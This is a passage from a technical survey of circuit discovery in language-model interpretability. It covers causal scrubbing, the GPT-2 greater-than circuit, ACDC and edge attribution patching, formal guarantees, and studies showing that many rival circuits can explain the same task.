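As a remedy, the researchers propose letting an opponent add details to an explanation. If the added details change the score considerably, the explanation omitted something important. But they had no general way to combine two explanations that divide the model differently, and they doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each of three approaches accepts some explanations that at least one of the others rejects.

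The procedure can also be hard to apply, because it needs other inputs that agree exactly on the relevant property, and the data may not contain any. It handles continuous quantities badly, since two activations are rarely equal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* deals with this second problem by limiting each node to two values, so that an explanation needn't account for how strongly a node responds.

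Some months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted not really knowing what the intermediate scores meant. An explanation that scores 50 per cent might be basically wrong, or mostly right with many small gaps. In a later review, Shlegeris described the main contribution as negative. The experiments had shown that induction was less simple than many people claimed, and tests on the names circuit had given mediocre results. Redwood Research abandoned interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thinks few others adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris now prefers to judge interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another commenter pointed to successful uses on very small models, including one that confirmed a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic.

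Some readers also worried that the test held circuits to too high a standard. One reply was that a true explanation should hold up under all the replacements it permits, however many there are. That is correct for an explanation taken literally, but the 35 per cent score for induction makes the simple account look worse than it was. The revisions that raised the score to 89 per cent kept the previous-token head and the induction heads in their original roles and mostly added sources of information, so the main error was the word "only" in each of the three claims.

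## Comparing years: automated search on a circuit already mapped by hand

The explanations of the names task and of induction are mostly about attention heads, with very little about MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task in which MLPs do most of the computation. GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply the next two digits, and any number above 32 makes sense. They mapped the circuit by hand, and other researchers then used it to test algorithms that search for circuits automatically.

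### Finding the parts

The prompts use 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage", with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. Hanna and colleagues left out years like 1700, which GPT-2 reads as a single token, so the last two digits are always a token of their own. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year, their main score was

probability difference = total probability of numbers above YY − total probability of numbers up to YY

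The model scored 81.7 per cent over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also do well on this measure, so the researchers also checked whether the probabilities jump just after YY, and found that they do.

In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01. A component that normally makes every year after 1732 more likely will instead do this for every year after 1701, including years that are wrong for the original prompt. As usual, this comparison misses components that do the same thing in both prompts, such as any that establish that a two-digit number should come next.

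Hanna and colleagues used path patching and worked backwards from the output. Of the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs, MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP at the last position can't read "32" from earlier in the sentence, so some attention head has to bring it there. Patching the paths through these MLPs showed that the MLPs rely heavily on one another, that MLP 9 also relies on head 9.1, and that MLP 8 relies on six more heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11).

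To test the whole circuit, the researchers let the normal prompt reach the output only along the circuit's paths and gave the rest of the model the 01 prompt. The score was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning wrong years received more probability than right ones.

### Working out what the parts do

The seven heads attend from the last position to the start year's final digits. When Hanna and colleagues projected the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary, the token that rose most was the one for those digits. They concluded from both findings that these heads pass the start year to the MLPs.

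Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also the main induction heads in the names circuit, which makes the label more plausible. In the example, "17" occurs twice and "32" follows the first occurrence, so an induction head at the second "17" should attend to "32" and raise its logit. The heads' usual behaviour would presumably be enough to provide the year, even though "32" itself is a wrong answer.

For the MLPs, Hanna and colleagues combined projection with two patching experiments. One corrupted only an MLP's direct path to the logits, and the other only its paths through later MLPs.

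| MLP | Pattern in its projected output | Drop in performance, direct path | Drop in performance, via later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Singles out the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after it | its only route | none |

MLPs 9, 10 and 11 therefore have a reasonably clear role, which is to make later years more likely. The evidence for MLP 8 shows which components it affects but not what it contributes, so it can't be labeled much more specifically than "supports the later MLPs".

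No single neuron in MLP 10 computes "greater than" on its own. Each neuron always adds the same pattern to the logits and can only vary the pattern's strength, so it can't move the cut-off from 32 for one prompt to 57 for another. Several neurons together can, because their relative strengths change with the start year. The ten most important of the 3,072 neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one.

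It is still unclear how the neurons come to have the right strengths. Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering the MLPs lie in order of the start year when plotted in two dimensions. This ordering would suit a comparison, but removing those dimensions hardly affected the model. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' output reduced the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. The ordering may therefore be a by-product, and some information about the year must reach the MLPs in another form or by another route.

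Hanna and colleagues then tried the circuit on different prompts. With "The price of that [luxury item] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", the original circuit recovered 88.9 per cent of the model's performance. With a rising list of years, it recovered only 67.8 per cent until they added MLP 7 and two more heads. The most informative prompts had a smaller number as the right answer, such as "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17". GPT-2 still gave larger numbers higher probability, and it used the same circuit to do so. The description "raises the probability of later years" fits this result better than "works out which years are possible". They also couldn't rule out that the MLPs act as a lookup table, having memorized which numbers come after each start year.

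### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

The manual search took many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues automated this part of the work with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the prompts, the corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. Start with the whole graph of the model as the current circuit H.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
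3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the signal on the edge with its value on the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
4. If D(H without the edge) − D(H) < τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. When no nodes remain to visit, return H.

D is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, though researchers can use a task metric instead. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.200. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.204, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.230. Because τ limits only the increase from each removal, many small increases can add up. Each decision also depends on the earlier ones, so the order in which edges are tested can change the result.

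On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found, and they included all five of its component types. One path ran from MLP 0 through heads in the middle layers to the late MLPs.

### Estimating thousands of patches at once

ACDC needs one run of the model for every candidate edge, as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that includes several of these algorithms, points out. Some of Conmy and colleagues' larger runs on GPT-2 Small took several hours, and larger models have many more edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v,

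score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇m

Here z is u's output on the clean prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇m is the rate at which the metric m changes with small changes in v's input. The product is the change in m that patching the edge would cause if that rate stayed constant. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

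But the rate often doesn't stay constant. Suppose a component outputs a single number z, and a later component adds z to the logit difference up to a ceiling of 1, so that m = min(z, 1). If z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers m from 1 to 0. But m is already at its ceiling when z is 3, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, as if it had no effect. The estimate can also be too large. If z is 0.6 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, patching raises m by only 0.4, but the gradient at 0.6 is 1, so the score is (3 − 0.6) × 1 = 2.4.

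Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced such errors with a technique called integrated gradients. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over n steps between the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/n) Σ ∇m at x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), for k = 1 to n

The symbols x and x′ stand for the clean and corrupted prompts as lists of token vectors, which can be blended in any proportion even though the words can't. They found that five steps were enough in practice. If z changes in proportion to the blend, the two examples come out like this:

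| Clean z | Corrupted z | True change in m | EAP | EAP-IG, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | +0.4 | +2.4 | +0.48 |

In the first row, the five steps fall at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. More steps would bring the score closer to −1. Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric. They can't use it with plain EAP because the divergence between the undisturbed model and itself is 0, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is also 0.

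On the greater-than task, EAP-IG's small circuits were more faithful than EAP's by about 0.1. The difference was larger for subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP gave a low score to the edge from the token vectors to MLP 0, which is essential for that task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that both methods still need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, so their scores depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, as in ordinary patching.

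### Why a match with a human circuit proves little

All 68 edges that ACDC found are in Conmy and colleagues' reference version of the circuit, but that version has 262 edges, so the algorithm recovered 26 per cent of them. Recovering every type of component is much easier than recovering every connection.

The reference is also partly a reconstruction. Conmy and colleagues started from a diagram of groups of components and joined every member of one group to every member of the next. They left out many connections to the heads' queries, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit. The reference can therefore include edges that nobody tested individually. Conmy and colleagues say that such circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

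The match also depends on the settings. To compare algorithms, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of reference edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with probability difference, the metric that had produced the 68 edges. A researcher studying a new task has no reference circuit, so they can't tell which setting works best.

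A closer match to the human circuits doesn't necessarily mean that a method estimates each edge's effect more accurately. Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched those circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, although ACDC measures the effects that EAP only estimates. On a task about completing Python documentation, EAP's scores predicted the effects of real patching poorly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

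Overlap also doesn't guarantee that a circuit works. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for "diamonds". The two circuits shared 58 per cent of their combined nodes. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. A single missing edge can matter more than dozens of shared ones. ACDC and the human researchers also used the same kind of intervention and the same prompts, so even if their circuits agreed perfectly, both would miss anything that this method hides.

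### What the search leaves to the researcher

For the greater-than task, ACDC returns a graph showing that signals travel from certain heads to certain MLPs. EAP also estimates how much each edge raises or lowers the metric. Neither output shows that the heads carry a year or that the MLPs make later years more likely. Researchers learned this from attention patterns, projections and patching direct and indirect paths separately. Hanna and colleagues found the label's main limitation only when they wrote prompts about wars that ended before they started, which no search over the original prompts would have suggested.

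Conmy and colleagues report an early use of ACDC on a task with no known circuit. The model had to complete sentences like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. In the resulting graph, many connections met in MLP 7 at the word "is", where researchers might not have thought to look. The team then checked attention patterns in ordinary runs and patched individual paths, as they would have in a manual study.

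The choice of node also limits the possible labels. ACDC treated each MLP as one node on this task, so it couldn't show that MLP 10's effect is spread over many neurons. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later applied feature-level graphs to the same task. Goodfire chose it because MLPs make up so much of the circuit.

### A common benchmark and a faster search

Comparison with a few hand-mapped circuits was a poor way to choose between search methods, so Mueller and colleagues included a track for circuit discovery in their MIB benchmark. A method submits either circuits of several sizes or a score for every component, which can be used to build them. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the curve (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). This avoids rewarding a method for doing well at only one size. In the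 original results, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that learn which parts to mask did best. In the shared task, a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods helped, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable, a problem that also affects whole circuits.

Because faithfulness can exceed 1, MIB has two scores. One adds up faithfulness across circuit sizes, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 gains more than one that matches the model exactly. The other measures how closely the circuit's behaviour resembles the model's, so faithfulness above 1 lowers the score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains its importance scores instead of calculating them from gradients, did very well on the first measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of this lead came from circuits that scored higher than the full model. Such circuits may be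 good at the task, but their high scores are weaker evidence that they show how the model does it.

Another way to save time is to test fewer components. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced accelerated path patching, which first discards heads that are unlikely to matter. It uses two scores that are quick to compute. One is a standard pruning score based on a head's weights and activity. The other multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the activity on clean and corrupted prompts, so a head that behaves the same way on both kinds of prompt gets a score close to zero. The method keeps heads selected by either score and applies path patching only to those. This removed 56 per cent of the heads on average and cut the search time by 59.6 to 93.3 per cent.

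On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, ordinary automated path patching found 8 heads. The accelerated version found 18, including 7 of those 8, and the resulting circuit performed slightly worse (76.7 per cent of the full model's logit difference, compared with 79.7). The accelerated version searches only attention heads and leaves every MLP in place. In this task, the heads deliver the year and the MLPs use it, so the result should not be treated as a complete greater-than circuit.

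### What a proof can guarantee

Every faithfulness score so far comes from a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted circuits that provably match the model over a whole continuous range. Their first guarantee concerns the input. With everything outside the circuit fixed at chosen values, they require

|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a distance ε of a given example

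To prove this, they join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves statements about all the inputs in a range, then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The second guarantee concerns ablation, where researchers replace the values of the parts outside the circuit. It requires the circuit to stay within δ of the model on the given examples for any replacement values the model could produce on some input in the chosen range. This addresses the objection that a circuit may look faithful only because researchers chose to use zeros, averages or values from a particular set of corrupted prompts.

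Hadad and colleagues tested their method on small image classifiers. For one set of everyday photographs, all of the proven circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the range, but only 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by ordinary sampling did. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 image filters instead of 16.5, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody has a proof of this kind for the greater-than circuit.

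Their third guarantee is that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. This can mean several things, which they illustrate with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network uses the operation ⊕, which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, and the network combines all six with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so the repeated values cancel and the output is x₂.

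| Type of minimality | What it guarantees | Example of a faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | The first five parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | x₂ |

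In the locally minimal example, each of the three parts seems essential when removed alone, although removing both copies of x₁ together would do no harm. A single pass that removes parts one by one, much as ACDC does, is certain to end in a subset-minimal circuit only if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property. In the names task, for instance, the 13-head circuit matched the model more closely than the 26-head circuit that contained it. Hadad and colleagues prove that if a faithful circuit must meet both of their robustness guarantees, adding parts can't make it unfaithful, under certain conditions on the ranges.

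None of these guarantees determines the role labels. In the toy network, one researcher might find the circuit with the single part x₂ and describe it as copying the second input. Another might find the circuit with x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂ and describe it as comparing the inputs, then using the first to recover the second. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and neither has a part that could be removed without losing that match.

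## Copying a repeated sequence: 75 circuits for one task

Like the toy network, trained language models can have rival circuits. Researchers can run the same search several times and get a different circuit each time. These circuits might reflect different mechanisms or be interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, investigated this by extracting 75 circuits for a single copying task.

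### Rare words and common words

Each prompt is a string of random words: five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word, as an induction head would. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models. They matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words that are single tokens for the models. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the four bands in their natural proportions. For each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they made three sets of prompts per condition and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 sets). In the corrupted prompts, they replaced the second copy of the five words with random words from the same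 band.

The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9 per cent of the time in every band. The smallest model's accuracy was only 30.1 per cent in the lowest band and 67.0 per cent in the highest, so its results are harder to interpret. The circuits from the larger models kept at least 80 per cent of their model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced its model's accuracy to 0.44 per cent or less.

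### Circuits that look specialized

The circuits at first suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.366. Of all the edges in that model's circuits, 15.4 per cent appeared in all five conditions. Circuits for rare words were also larger in the four bigger models.

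But circuits from the same word-frequency band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. In the largest model, same-band circuits had an average overlap of 0.385, and across the five models, same-band overlap was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher than overlap between bands. The difference is statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges the search selects, but most of the variation comes from repeating the search on new prompts.

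The next question was whether the edges that vary do different work. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions. They added further edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the edges' own band

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the added edges help every band equally, and 0 means they help only their own. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 0.81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

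Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as ones found in a single condition, but this seems inconsistent with their other results. They report that single-condition edges contribute almost nothing, yet in every model the gain from the added edges equals the whole difference between the universal core and the full circuit. The test probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, it still shows that these edges don't help one band much more than the others, but it doesn't show that single-condition edges are useful.

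The universal core alone kept 71 per cent of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the lost accuracy in the four bigger models.

Redundancy could explain both results. When either of two edges can serve the same function, as at an OR junction, ACDC keeps only one, and small differences between prompts may determine which. Across five searches, each edge may be missing from at least one circuit, so the universal core would include neither. But one of them must appear in at least three of the five circuits.

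The heads whose roles researchers understand best were the most stable. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the target belonged to the universal core. Previous-token heads were also over-represented there, while heads that mostly attend to the start of the text were under-represented. A researcher who ran a single search on rare words might have labelled a less stable edge "handles rare words", but the transfer results would not have supported that label. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that circuits for different inputs differ in structure but tests show no corresponding difference in what they do.

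The circuits did have a small accuracy advantage on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation instead. But in the three largest models, the circuits barely worked under zero ablation, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but it was numerically larger in those three models, at about 0.05 to 0.07. A weak specialization therefore remains possible.

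The models also settle on rare words later than common ones, about 78 to 90 per cent of the way through their layers compared with 61 to 72 per cent. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not find out why.

### Swapping internal states between bands

A circuit can transfer to another band even if the model represents the two kinds of word differently. To check whether it does, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band, at a chosen layer, and patched it into a run on a prompt from another band. They then checked whether the model gave the first prompt's target.

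At the best layer, swaps between bands worked at least 94 per cent of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Their success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points from that of swaps within a band. The swap never worked in the first three layers, so the test can fail.

The best layers were late ones, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have found the target and written it at the last position. The result is therefore good evidence that the late layers read rare and common words in the same format, but weaker evidence that earlier layers find them in the same way.

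### A control with two real mechanisms

Finding no separate mechanisms would mean little if these tests could not detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt, the cue, determined which rule applied. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier copy of the last token and answer with the token that followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorized in training.

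Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the opposite. This established, without any circuit search, that the rules relied on different components. The researchers then applied their usual procedure to the six models:

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Transfer |
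|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different prompts | 0.789 | 0.999 (share of accuracy kept) |
| Different rules | 0.211 | −0.056 (transfer efficiency) |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, whereas transfer efficiency between frequency bands was at least 0.81. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use different types of component. The control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, and such overlap seems more likely in a model trained on ordinary text.

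Bayat Makou and colleagues also extracted 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite grammatical number comes between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99 between the three bands they could match for word length, and the edges found in at least three of the five conditions again kept nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

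The study covers one family of models and two tasks, and it varies only word frequency. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, the circuits would transfer perfectly and the analysis would miss the difference. Repeating the analysis with EAP-IG, which selects quite different edges, gave circuits an advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points on their own frequency band.

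### Scoring components or scoring edges

All these results come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them.

For example, suppose a model has three components, A, B and C. A sends information to B and C, B sends information to C, and C produces the answer. The route through B adds 1 to the logit difference, and the direct edge from A to C adds 3. A search finds the edges A→B and B→C but misses A→C.

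| Evaluation | A→B | B→C | A→C | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | kept | kept | ablated | 1 | 25% |
| Source-level | kept | kept | kept | 4 | 100% |

Under source-level evaluation, the circuit gets a perfect score without its most important edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the universal core at both source level and edge level, and source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The gaps are large partly because the universal core is incomplete. The full circuits of the largest model had an edge-level accuracy of 88 per cent, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

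Miller and colleagues, who re-tested the names circuit, list six choices behind any such score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what values to insert, which token positions to target, whether to remove the clean signal or restore it, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. In seven well-known studies, no two teams made the same choices. For the names circuit, the version closest to Wang and colleagues' description, with edges ablated at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

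A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 2 / 2.5 = 80 per cent. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 50 and 200, gives 125 per cent. Averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores on the names circuit.

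Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges. They think most of the other choices depend on what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that includes how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one that explains only which name it chooses. They also showed that a good search method can look bad when the search and the reference circuit use different kinds of ablation. On two small compiled transformers, three search methods had failed to recover the reference circuits exactly, but all three succeeded once the ablations matched.

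### Why there may be no single right circuit

Better scoring would not remove every ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Anything outside the circuit is set to 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
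| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On normal inputs, all three circuits are perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest doesn't help, because the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally good. Only the circuit with both components also predicts what happens when a researcher sets A or B directly. If researchers haven't run those interventions, the paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the circuits.

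In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 consistent ways to label every neuron as a logic gate.

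So many labels can fit because each one depends on where the researcher divides a neuron's activations into "off" and "on". For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.25 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.75 it computes AND. Either label may be acceptable if the labels of the later neurons are consistent with it.

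Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. They wrote two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing a value had the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways. The test is stricter than matching activations, but here it still didn't single out one explanation.

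Larger networks had more explanations: among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because less of the network was unused. Language models have many more components than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so the counts can't simply be scaled up to language models.

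Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not always need to be unique. One that correctly predicts a network's behaviour, or lets people control it, may be useful even if other explanations work equally well. Uniqueness matters more for a role label, which is a claim about what a particular part does.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for rival circuits on the names task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their search method penalized the reuse of edges from an earlier result. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each chose the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The researchers argue that both circuits are part of the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads.

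In the paper's experiment, removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. So the second circuit doesn't keep performing the task once the first is removed. Either the 96 edges they share are essential to the second circuit, or the rest of the model interferes with it. A search that trains its selection of edges may also assemble a circuit that can solve the task but that the intact model hardly uses.

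### When the differences matter

Other researchers have found circuits for the same task that are not interchangeable. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in the names task or putting a sentence in the passive. In three models, they used EAP-IG to extract a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

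Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and one way (0.55), though it was lower for pairs that transferred in neither direction (0.45). This supports Bayat Makou and colleagues' advice to test circuits on each other's prompts instead of comparing their edges.

A circuit can also score high on faithfulness when it combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, then extracted a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the scores of the circuits extracted for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes. Only 28 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both single-task circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to just one of them.

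Rai and colleagues therefore propose data-driven circuit discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. Their version scores every edge separately for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores and extracts one circuit per group. It separated different tasks completely, and it put the two variants into largely separate groups in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of those pairs, different circuits clearly explained different variants, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random splitting. The researchers also supplied the number of variants to expect within a task, which they would not know for a new dataset.

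Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the task fixed and varied the analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation of how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using circuit discovery would give the same account. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software on the names task in GPT-2 Small, varying the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many components took part.

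Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored the part of the statement about size, disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits.

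Mahale also replied directly to the idea of phantom specialization. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right and wrong. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but chance would have produced about 59.7 per cent, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

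### What would reconcile the results

Some of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts in the larger models, but they did not correct for chance. Circuits for the largest model are right 88 per cent of the time on average, and two such circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79 per cent of prompts (0.88² + 0.12²). For the 410-million-parameter model, where average accuracy is 96 per cent, they would agree on about 92 per cent. The reported agreement is roughly what unrelated errors would produce, so the copying circuits may be equally accurate on average and still fail on different prompts, as Mahale's do.

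A low kappa is also weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. Across circuit sizes, the average accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51 to 95 per cent. Circuits near 51 per cent barely perform the task, so we have little reason to expect them to agree. Circuits near 95 per cent agree on most prompts, and a low kappa means only that their few errors fall on different prompts. The ablation could cause such errors even if the circuits do the task in the same way.

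The studies also changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule, but adding a third person to the names task may require another step. All nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, which fits this explanation. Copying may have one main mechanism in these models while the names task has several, as Franco and colleagues' two families of circuits suggest. Mahale's settings included several kinds of ablation, and Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of ablation can change what a circuit has to do. Some of the rival statements may therefore answer different questions.

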